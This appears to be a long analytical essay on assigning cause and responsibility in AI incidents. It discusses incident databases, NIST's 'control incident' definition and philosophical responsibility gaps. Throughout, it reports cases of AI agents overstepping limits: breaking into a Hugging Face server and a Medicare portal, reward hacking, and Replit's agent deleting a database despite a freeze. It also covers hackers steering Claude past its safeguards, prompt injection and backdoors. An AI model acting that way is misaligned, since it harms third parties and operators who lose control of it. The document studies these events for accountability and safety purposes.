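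Suppose OpenAI's managers saw a one-in-fifty chance of a break-in when they resumed testing on 7 July, and that the restart would be decisive if one happened. Their blame would be 1/50. If they should have known what an internal team had noticed in May, a reasonable estimate might have been one in three, and their blame would rise to 1/3. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the argument would be about which knowledge to judge the managers by. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have judged people by what they knew, what they should have known or what they learned afterwards.

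### Why people still name one cause

People rarely give a list of causes when asked what caused an incident. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses an experiment in which participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message.

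The problem would not have occurred without both of them, so each is a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1. But on a scale from 1 to 7, participants on average agreed that the professor had caused it (5.2) and disagreed that the assistant had (2.8). Other researchers repeated the experiment and found a smaller gap (4.05 against 2.51). When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the ratings were 3.0 for him and 3.53 for the assistant.

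Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people imagine how events would have gone if something abnormal had been normal. People readily picture the professor obeying the rule but seldom picture the assistant giving up a pen she was entitled to. This habit is useful because it directs attention to what somebody should change. Halpern and Hitchcock built the idea into the formal definition by ranking possible versions of events from more to less normal. They favour the cause whose removal leads to the most normal version.

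"Normal" can mean several things here, including what usually happens, what morality or an institution's rules require, and how a machine is supposed to work. Hitchcock and Knobe also found the effect in a case about a machine, so people can single out a malfunctioning AI system as the cause without treating it as a wrongdoer.

The label for the Replit case depends on which norm one applies. Someone who thinks an agent should ask before changing anything will see the deletion as misalignment, because the model didn't ask. Someone who thinks software companies should keep test and live data apart will see it as bad engineering by Replit. Someone who thinks customers should keep their own copies of valuable data will call it user error. All three can agree on every fact about what would have prevented the loss.

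Halpern and Hitchcock describe disagreements of this kind over a neighbour who fails to water a homeowner's flowers, which die in hot weather. Some philosophers blame only the weather, and others say the neighbour's inaction was also a cause. Still others say it was a cause only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Similarly, whether people see Anthropic's lack of an identity check as a cause of the GTG-1002 intrusions or as part of the background depends on whether they think AI companies ought to verify security testers.

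Judging an incident by what usually happens can identify a different cause from judging it by what ought to happen. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticises Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of normality and proposes a separate notion of norms. The AI cases give a reason to separate the two. When Willison called it unsurprising that unfiltered agents with an open connection had attacked real targets, he was judging them by what such agents tend to do, and by that standard the set-up was the unusual factor. AISI judged the same agents by what they ought to do when it used the phrase "alignment failures". As agents break rules more often, judging by what is usual shifts the blame towards whoever gave them access, although the rule-breaking is no more acceptable than before.

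According to *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, when an outcome needs two people's actions and one of them violates a norm, people rate the violator as more of a cause and the other person as less of one. If this result carries over to AI incidents, news that a user broke the terms of service would make the company seem less of a cause, even if people learned nothing new about the company.

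The effect depends on the causal structure, though. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, predicted and found that when either of two actions would have been enough to cause the outcome, people rate the abnormal one as less of a cause. Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Two types of typicality* (2012) reports experiments that challenge the prevailing account of how statistical norms affect these judgements. The evidence that prescriptive rules influence these judgements is stronger than the evidence for any one theory of why they do.

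Some norms are still better than others. Halpern and Hitchcock say that people can defend or criticise a norm on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to in court. They add that a norm such as "don't cause problems" is no help, because nobody can tell who broke it without first deciding who caused the problem. "Models should be aligned" and "companies should release safe products" have the same defect if the only evidence of a breach is the harm itself. Lemkin's written freeze is a much better norm because he set it before the deletion and specified exactly what the agent must not do.

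*AUDITA* (2026) describes a system that includes such duties when assigning responsibility for a bad result that several AI agents produced together. In its tests, one agent solved mathematics problems, and another combined the answers and had a declared duty to prevent certain errors. Naming only the solver that made a mistake left out a but-for cause in almost every incident, because the second agent should have caught the mistake. The full method's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.170, compared with 0.589 for an AI judge and 0.408 for a version without the duties.

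The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because the researchers defined the correct answers by the same kind of duties that the method uses. It still shows that a precise verdict is possible once everyone accepts a list of who had to do what. The agents in the tests had declared duties, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and the makers of Artifactory have no such agreed list.

### Keeping the labels for the sake of the remedies

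The labels might still be useful for identifying remedies. Readers of Grace's story about Bob and his business-planning AI argued that if fixing either Bob or the AI would have averted the disaster, the two categories cover even a case that fits neither neatly.

The defence assumes that the harm needed both a misuser and a misaligned model, and it works when that is true. For example, GTG-1002's attacks would have failed if Anthropic had kept the hackers out, and probably also if Claude had recognised what it was doing and refused.

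The defence is weaker where a backup exists, such as competitors who will buy the system whatever Bob does. One reader objected that solving the technical problem might even encourage Bob to buy, because the AI would then do what he wanted. Another answered that Bob would then control the AI's resources, so the future need not be worthless. If so, the outcome depends on how Bob and people like him use those resources, which is again the question of misuse.

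Many real cases do not involve both misalignment and misuse. Nobody misused the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a perfect defence against malicious users would not have stopped the attack. Grok did what its users asked, and training it to follow their wishes more closely would have produced more of the same pictures. In the Replit case, a separate database would have been enough to prevent the damage. The two labels are useful names for two kinds of remedy, but neither covers changes in how people deployed the system, which would have helped in most of these incidents.

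A remedy for one problem may also make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this is plausible for several ways of training and steering models. One is training on people's ratings, usually to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful, honest model is more likely to give dangerous information to someone who wants it. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users find ways past it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity. It can make a model more or less honest, depending on who is using it.

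Their underlying argument is that a criminal needs a controllable system. A criminal can't carry out a plan with many steps using a model that ignores instructions, so work that makes a model dependable for honest users also makes it dependable for criminals. The extent of the danger depends on what access people have. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to talk it out of its rules, but retraining it requires a service that the developer offers or a copy of the model itself. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives everyone a copy they can retrain.

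Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about catastrophes involving future systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative." They suggest the same trade-off might exist for current systems, with less severe consequences. The GTG-1002 campaign offers some support for this, since Claude's unreliability hindered the hackers.

The trade-off also depends on whose wishes the model follows. If developers align it with one group, people outside that group have no protection from what the group wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the conceptual argument fails if the model serves everyone whose interests matter morally. An agent that respected website owners' wishes as well as its operator's would have stayed out of the Medicare portal. It would also have been less useful to GTG-1002, unless the hackers persuaded it that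 the owners had agreed.

So whether a remedy would have prevented one past incident is too narrow a test. A model that obeyed Lemkin perfectly would have kept his records safe, but the same obedience could help another user destroy someone else's. Preventing that requires a limit on what any user can order the model to do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more confidence in measures that seem likely to reduce both risks, such as risk assessments by outsiders before release, clearer liability for harm, and checks on who a company's customers are. Training that keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets hostile input may also avoid the trade-off, because it does not aim to give the model new goals. Customer checks would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was its own customer, but an outside assessor could have asked why agents with their filters switched off shared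 a server that led to the internet.

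## How incident databases and government agencies classify mixed cases

People who classify thousands of incidents cannot build a causal model of each one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit reports, instead sorts its cases using short lists of options. One set of options comes from a taxonomy of AI risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed. The causal part of the taxonomy has three fields, and every coded incident gets one value in each.

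- **Entity** is the main cause as the report presents it. The value is "AI" if the harm came from the system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content. It is "Human" if the harm came from people's actions, such as choosing poor training data or using the system improperly. "Other" covers anything else, including ambiguous cases.
- **Intent** records whether the harm was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing some goal.
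- **Timing** records whether the harm came before or after deployment, which here means the point when end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

In August 2026 the database held these values for 988 incidents:

| Field | Most common value | Next | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 (71%) | Human: 281 (28%) | 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 (57%) | Intentional: 416 (42%) | 12 (1%) |
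| Timing | After deployment: 958 (97%) | Before deployment: 22 (2%) | 8 (1%) |

Mixed causes could be common even though only 8 incidents are listed under "Other", because coders have to name the main cause of each incident. They put a case with four causes under whichever looks largest and leave the other three out of the count.

### Whose intent the field records

Coders filled in the fields separately, which produced an odd combination. They marked 416 incidents as intentional but only 281 as caused by humans. Even if all 281 were marked intentional, along with all 8 under "Other", at least 127 incidents must be marked as both intentional and caused by AI, which, read literally, would mean that AI systems did harm on purpose.

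The taxonomy has a separate class for "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but it contains at most 8 incidents. The class belongs to a wider group of 261 system failures, and coders put 253 of those under lack of capability or robustness.

Deepfakes are a more likely explanation for many of the 127. When a swindler uses an AI system to generate a deceptive video, the intent value describes the swindler, but the entity value describes the system because generating harmful content counts as the system's action. MIT reports on its site that making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the systems in the database. Someone looking for misalignment by filtering the data for intentional harm by AI would probably find a lot of ordinary fraud.

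The Hugging Face break-in is a clear case of misalignment, but a coder would still have to guess what two of the three fields mean. The agents expected to break in but OpenAI did not expect them to, so the intent value depends on whose goal the coder considers. The timing is also mixed, because only some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI was already selling.

The database also sorts incidents by type of risk, and those classes can omit a company's role. "Creating humiliating or sexual imagery" is an example under malicious actors and misuse, so the Grok pictures would go there. That class fits the users who asked for them, but it doesn't record the button that xAI put under strangers' photographs. Adam Raine's death could go under overreliance, exposure to toxic content (which includes harmful advice and encouragement) or lack of robustness, and each class suggests a different remedy.

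Almost no incidents in the database are classified under misaligned goals, but this is weak evidence about how often misalignment occurs. Many of the incidents involve older systems that had little ability to pursue goals. For newer systems, news stories usually report the failure but seldom show what the system understood, so lack of capability is the natural classification. Someone who read only Lemkin's posts could defend that classification even for the Replit deletion.

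The MIT fields are still useful for finding similar cases quickly and for answering broad questions, such as whether deliberate harm is growing as a share of all reports. They do not reliably identify the cause of a single incident.

### Who does the coding, and how well coders agree

The database's own page does not identify who filled in the three fields. Its founder, Sean McGregor, told a government workshop in May that people review the submissions and that "humans and machines" classify them (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). On MIT's site, a language model classifies the incidents, in a system that the company Arcola AI built and runs. MIT describes about half of the incidents as intentional, compared with 42 percent in the database's copy, so the two sets of classifications may come from different rounds of coding.

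MIT states that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no figure and refers to a forthcoming article. Without a figure, readers can't tell whether the model is very reliable, because the experts themselves may often disagree.

A bare percentage would not settle the matter either, because coders agree partly by luck. Suppose two coders assigned values at random, in the proportions found in the database. They would agree on timing 94 percent of the time, simply because nearly everything is "after deployment". They would agree on entity 58 percent of the time and on intent 50 percent. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

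kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agreed on the entity in a hypothetical 80 percent of cases, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The chance figures come from the database's own counts. Entity and intent are the two fields that matter for telling misuse from misalignment, so MIT's article would need to report agreement on them separately from agreement on timing.

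High agreement would not prove that the codes are right, because coders and models that read the same press release can make the same mistake. The entity field records what a report presents as the main cause, so if a company attributes an incident to its customers, the field will list people as the cause. MIT warns that the reports vary in quality, that voluntary reporting skews the sample, and that readers should treat any pattern as indicative.

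### Schemes that separate the human causes

Using more categories can recover some of the detail lost in a choice between "AI" and "Human". *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, by Mia Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses cases from the same database to describe six ways AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which comes from using a system in a particular setting.

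Hoffmann's scheme includes harm that developers and operators did not intend. It separates a swindler from a careless supervisor, whereas MIT's "Human" value would cover both. It also separates people who use an AI system to attack others from people who attack the system itself. But its main division is still by intent. Replit's agent failed and so did its oversight, so an analyst who assigned only one mechanism would have to leave out one of those failures.

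*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), by Megan Li, Wendy Bickersteth and colleagues, covers 499 publicly reported incidents. It describes what went wrong, what harm followed, who suffered it, and which of these tend to occur together. Most of the incidents arose from how people used the systems, but the harm mostly affected people other than the users. The Grok images fit that pattern. A single label such as "misuse" would omit the fact that the typical victim was not a user.

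The finding about use needs some caution because it depends on public reports. What a user typed often becomes public, while a developer's decisions about training and testing usually stay inside the company. Any count based on news coverage will therefore tend to show more user fault than an investigation with full access would. Li and her colleagues recommend giving priority to measures such as public disclosure and education, which would do little for a woman whose photograph someone else edits.

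Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan (2025) drop the single class altogether in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Drawing on methods from systems safety, they list three kinds of factor that can contribute to the same incident:

- System-related factors concern how people built the agent, for example what its training data contained.
- Contextual factors concern what the agent met while working, such as a prompt injection.
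- Cognitive factors concern how the agent handled its task, for example if it misunderstood a request.

In the Medicare case, an analyst could record OpenAI's missing safeguards, the flaw in the portal and the agent's disregard for its owner's permission without ranking them. This suits an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat, but is less useful to a government that wants to know whether misuse is rising, because incidents with three factors each are hard to reduce to a single count. The framework also requires activity logs and details of the agent's tools, which outsiders rarely have.

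### The American definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named one kind of agent failure, jointly with two security agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. Their ten voluntary practices for handling incidents are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

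According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits imposed by the operator. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and must serve to define the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The official term is "SI control incident" because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

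The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into somebody else's server. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' other examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders, and misuse of physical machinery.

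The new category covers "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take. If an outsider plants a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the action counts as instructed. So does an action triggered by an intentional backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody built into the model and can set off later. In both cases an attacker chose what would happen, so the defenders have to find the attacker and block their access.

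An action counts as a control incident if it was significant and broke the operator's limits, whether it resulted from reward hacking, recklessness or a misunderstanding. Under this definition, nobody has to decide whether a prompt-injected agent was misused or misaligned, or whether it "knew" it was doing harm, which is the test that Shah and colleagues use for misalignment.

### Three cases under the definition

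The definition sorts some incidents more easily than others.

| Case | Did anyone direct the action? | Did it break the operator's limits? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Yes, the hackers | Anthropic's limits, on the hackers' orders | No |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Anthropic ordered an attack, but on a practice target | Implicit ones | Probably |
| Medicare portal | No sign that anyone did | Probably implicit ones | Probably |

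The GTG-1002 campaign falls outside the definition of a control incident because the group's members gave Claude the targets and approved the attacks. This classification depends little on who counts as the operator, since Claude broke none of the hackers' known limits and an adversary directed the breach of Anthropic's. The classification is sensible, but it doesn't cover whether Claude should have recognised the espionage and refused. Someone who studied only control incidents would therefore miss cases in which a model was too easily fooled.

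The hidden account that Claude created is harder to classify, since the hackers may not have asked for it. If "directed" covered only the steps a person spells out, that step would count as undirected, but so would almost everything an agent does, because people usually assign tasks without specifying each step. A broader reading, in which an instruction covers the ordinary means of carrying it out, fits the hackers' case better. It fits other cases less well, since an operator who tells an agent to stop customers from leaving has not obviously ordered it to harass them.

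The incidents in Anthropic's tests probably qualify, whether the models were reckless or honestly mistaken, because the definition covers "implicit" limits. Anthropic meant the exercise to stay inside a simulation, and attacking a real company broke that limit even though nobody had written it down. The false statement about the internet doesn't rule the incidents out, because the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error. An official could have applied the label in July, months before anyone understood what Mythos 5 believed.

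Nothing public suggests that anyone told the Medicare agent to run commands on a server. It is harder to show whether the agent broke OpenAI's limits without seeing the prompt. An implicit limit is easy to infer, though, because OpenAI surely did not want its research agents breaking into government websites, and it later treated the event as misaligned behaviour.

But the case exposes a gap in the definition, which refers only to limits that the operator imposed, not to what Services Australia wanted. If a company deployed an agent with no limits and it broke into a stranger's server, the intrusion would still be a cybersecurity incident for the victim, but it would be hard to name any control that the agent had compromised. It is therefore harder to say that an agent exceeded its operator's limits when the operator set few of them.

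NIST's document names only organisations that train or test agents as its main readers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that none of the outside organisations hit in recent incidents was doing either at the time. He argues that the event is an intrusion from the victim's side and should be reported as one. He also objects that excluding prompt injection leaves a blind spot.

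He is right about the readership. The criticism about victims is only partly fair, because under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through. Leaving out prompt injection is also defensible if other guidance covers it, and NIST already treats it as a cybersecurity problem. A company whose data has leaked may still have to read two sets of guidance to learn which one applies.

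### When nobody yet knows who directed the agent

An analyst at BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling access, argued in an article the company sponsored that instructed and uninstructed actions are hard to tell apart because an agent's intent is often unknown when the incident happens. At that point, he wrote, an investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. He would therefore begin by asking whose credentials the agent used. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises his article.

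That advice suits what his company sells, but recent events support the objection. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its break-in before it knew who was responsible. If Services Australia had noticed strange commands reaching its portal in June, it could not have told from the server whether someone had ordered the attack or tricked the agent into it, or whether the agent had come up with it on its own.

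Strictly, the definition depends on whether somebody directed the agent, which is easier to establish than intent. An injected command is text, so an investigator can find it if the operator kept a record of what the agent read. Backdoors are much harder to rule out because they are in the model's weights, which nobody can simply read. Calling an action uninstructed therefore means that an investigator looked for a hidden instruction and didn't find one, and new evidence could overturn that conclusion months later.

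The recommended first steps are much the same for misalignment and misuse, which limits the harm from early uncertainty about the cause. Staff stop the agent, pause similar ones, cancel the credentials it reached and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights. The cause matters more when they decide what to repair. If the agent followed instructions planted in a web page, the operator needs to stop it from obeying such text. If the agent chose the action itself, better filtering of web pages wouldn't remove its tendency to act that way.

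Rerunning an incident can help identify its cause, but one rerun proves little. Participants at a NIST workshop in May noted that AI systems may produce different results under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Rerunning the incident many times, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem, but victims have neither the original model nor the complete session record that this requires.

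Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short standard record for each serious event. The record would state what the agent was assigned, what it did beyond that, who detected it and how, and what happened to third parties. It would separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent, so a later investigator could change the classification without starting again. The agent's own explanation, however fluent, would not replace the logs. This is a sound rule, given that the Replit agent described its own behaviour in terms of panic.

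A common record would also make incidents easier to count. The Mitiga executive found roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or tests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but by his own tally the true number was above 80. Such a gap can arise partly because people count different units. Anthropic counted runs that hit the same target as one incident, while AISI also counted single actions, so two officials could publish very different totals for the same events without either misreporting them.

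### NIST's plan to put misuse and malfunction together

NIST intends to cover more of these cases in its general guidance on responding to incidents. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories. "AI under attack" covers harm to an AI system, such as theft of a model, poisoned training data or prompt injection. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm caused by the use or failure of an AI system.

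The examples of misuse in NIST's slides include a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider, which closely resembles GTG-1002. The slides list reward hacking, false statements, and sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm as malfunctions. The behaviour the Raine family alleges would be a malfunction by that list, but OpenAI told the court that any cause lay in Adam's misuse. The slides don't settle the lawsuit or establish what ChatGPT did, but they show that two careful readers can classify the same conversations, one as malfunction and the other as misuse.

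NIST's report on the workshop keeps the same division. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines. Organisations have detailed federal advice on agents that break out of a test, but advice on chatbots that harm their users is still only a tentative plan.

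Putting misuse and malfunction in one part lets a hospital whose AI system has given dangerous advice take the same early steps without first establishing whether somebody deliberately provoked it. But misuse and malfunction need different remedies, so Part B would have to separate them again to cover prevention.

The border between attack and misuse is also less firm than the plan implies. McGregor argued at the workshop that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails, so he would call it a security incident if someone got a company's hosted model to answer a request it is not supposed to answer. On this view, GTG-1002 belongs in Part A as well as Part B, because the hackers defeated Claude's safeguards in order to attack others. If they had asked the same questions of a model without safeguards, it would have been only misuse.

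McGregor also explained why the categories may fill up unevenly. Companies cooperate on security because sharing information about attackers makes all their products safer. They also need records of accidents and malfunctions, but those records can become evidence in a product liability suit, and he called them "politically challenging" to collect. A national database built on voluntary reports could therefore contain many reports of attacks and few of malfunctions, whatever the real proportions. McGregor suggested that governments, as large users of AI, have their own interest in recording the failures that companies would rather not record.

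## Who is responsible when many people and a machine contribute

A complete list of what contributed to an incident does not settle who should answer for it. Business leaders disagree about this even when the mistake is an ordinary one at the office. In October 2026 the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Adaptive Advantage*, which surveyed more than 1,000 managers, directors, executives, owners and founders. It asked who should be responsible if a chatbot makes a significant error, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of Bloomberg's coverage. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives the answers in round figures:

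| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The employee using the AI | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The vendor of the AI | About 10% |
| Not sure | About 10% |

Entrepreneur words the question slightly differently, as who *is* responsible when AI systems make "consequential" errors. An employee might think her manager should answer for an error and still expect to take the blame herself, so the wording could have changed the result. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders the question, they most often said they had never thought about it. The disagreement may therefore come more from companies that have not decided than from people with opposing principles.

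Surveys that offered different options got different answers. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports a survey by Avalara, a tax-software company, in which 23 percent said responsibility for an agent's failure was unclear or lay with no one. Another 22 percent named the vendor, if the contract said so, and 16 percent named the executive who had approved the investment. In a survey by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, 28 percent named the board or an executive, the most common answer. The reported Wharton answers don't include a senior executive, so they can't show how many people would have blamed one.

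People may disagree about who is responsible for either of two reasons. Several people may each be partly at fault, which makes it hard to say who did what. Or everyone involved may have a good excuse, even though the harm seems to call for blame. Philosophers treat these as separate problems because better records and clearer duties can solve the first but may not help with the second.

### The problem of many hands

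The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the outcome. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because this ignores subordinates who had more influence on the result. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because this holds no individual responsible. Thompson wanted to judge each official by their own contribution, and to accept ignorance or compulsion as an excuse only where it was genuine.

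Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing safety hardware, weak testing and a slow response to complaints all contributed, and no single person was responsible for all of them. She named three further obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

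All of these obstacles have counterparts in the agent incidents. OpenAI says it cannot catch every broken training task at its scale, which may be true, but it describes the broken tasks as if no one were responsible for them. Contracts have changed somewhat since 1996. In Avalara's survey, the vendor was fully liable for an agent's errors in 38 percent of contracts and shared liability with the customer in 42 percent. But a contract binds only the parties who signed it. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI covering the Medicare portal, and the women in the Grok pictures had not signed any contract either.

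In a case of many hands, somebody is at fault, and an investigator with enough documents could in principle work out each person's share, however small.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a problem that no quantity of documents would solve. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) he argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
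2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets both conditions. The manufacturer answers if the machine fails in normal use, and the operator answers for using it wrongly.
3. A learning machine acts on what it has picked up from experience, and nobody wrote its behaviour down as rules that a person could check.
4. The manufacturer and the operator therefore cannot predict or control some of what it does, however careful they are.
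5. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic and concluded that society would have to deal with the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow reached the opposite conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, the commander didn't choose this one, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so armies should not use such weapons.

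Today's models fit the third step well, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. They fit other parts less well, because Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning in use, whereas a released model usually has fixed weights and its developer can test it thousands of times beforehand. AIhub argues that the usual way of finding fault assumes human agents, sequential decisions and traceable causes. Hundreds of agents working in parallel break the first two assumptions. The third held better than one might expect in the Hugging Face attack, because METR could read the agents' reasoning, which investigators of a human conspiracy can rarely do.

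### Responsibility for taking the risk

Most critics attack the step from "nobody could predict it" to "nobody is responsible". A man who lets a strange dog loose in a playground knows that he cannot predict whether it will bite anyone, and he can be held responsible for letting it go. In the same way, people who deploy a system they know to be unpredictable can be held responsible for deploying it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), and Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), both doubt that machines create the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described. Tigard points out that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and demanding amends, and that these can adapt to new technology. Königs asks believers in the gap to specify when it occurs and explain why it would be so bad.

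The reply works well when the company was careless, but less well when it took every reasonable precaution and something terrible happened anyway. The company is then responsible for a reasonable gamble, which deserves little or no blame, even though the harm may be enormous. Defenders of the responsibility gap can say this mismatch is what they meant. Königs's second question still applies, because people already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and victims can be compensated without anyone being blamed.

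*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into four. These are easier to apply to real incidents than a single gap, because an incident can have one without the others.

| Gap | What is missing | Where it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | An attack that careful testing would not have predicted |
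| Moral accountability | Anyone able to explain the action to those it affected | Yue's inbox, where neither she nor outsiders can say why the agent kept deleting |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens and their representatives can obtain | The Medicare portal, while OpenAI's prompt and the government's review stay private |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Leaders who had never considered who was responsible |

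MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the org chart* describes an experiment in which managers reviewed documents they were told came from either an unnamed AI tool or "Alex-3", an AI member of the team. Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference. But managers whose companies already had such "AI employees" checked Alex-3's work 16 percent less intensively than the tool's, and they shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. One manager said that at a company with an agent called Kevin, people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

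A difference that appears in one subgroup but not in the whole sample could be chance, and companies that name their agents may differ in other ways. The finding is still plausible. Managers usually feel responsible for a human subordinate's mistakes, as the researcher Wiles explained in The New York Times' *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), and they seem to feel the same about a tool's. They apparently don't feel this way about an AI "employee." The managers in the experiment could have checked the work, so they were not in the position Matthias described, but they no longer saw checking it as their responsibility.

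MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* asked a panel of experts whether holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches. Sixty-nine percent agreed and a quarter disagreed. Some of those who disagreed warned that "AI exceptionalism" could distract from holding people and organisations to account. The wording of the question may have contributed to their disagreement, since it treated the agent as the thing to hold accountable.

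### The nearest human

When responsibility is hard to place, it tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even with little control over what it did. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

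The Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed ended in a similar way. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The backup driver, who according to investigators had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, so the case also shows a limit of Elish's idea. The person in the crumple zone may deserve some of the blame, but the problem is that they also take the blame that others deserve.

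Offices that use agents create many such positions. Leeron Walter, an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, described an American retailer where an employee automated customer emails with AI. A mistake in the instructions caused the system to send false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The employee made the mistake, but somebody had also let the system send thousands of messages without a limit or review.

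Human approval can produce the same result less visibly. In the Wharton survey, 48 percent of managers let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and only 17 percent let it act on its own under monitoring or spot checks. Someone who clicks through forty approvals an hour is mostly putting their name on record, not checking the work. Senior staff face this problem too. CIO (2026) reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives in which two-thirds of the heads of IT and technology said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

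Donna Wilczek of Basware, an invoicing software company, offers a better rule in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, and a reviewer is responsible for the decisions they can actually make. By this rule, Amazon's engineer is responsible for starting the repair with Kiro, and whoever set the engineer's permissions and did not require a second approval is responsible for those choices. The rule is harder to apply when the process owner is a customer like Lemkin, who owned his app but could not separate its databases.

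### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face break-in is the best test case for these ideas because OpenAI and METR published so much about it and no user intended the harm. The table lists the main parties before the attack of 11 to 13 July.

| Party | What it knew or could have known | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Those who trained the model | That some training tasks were broken; they found the rewarded cheating in the records afterwards | Which behaviour earned rewards |
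| Those who set up the test | That the filters were off and that no model had ever solved some of the tasks | The prompt, the budgets and the shared server |
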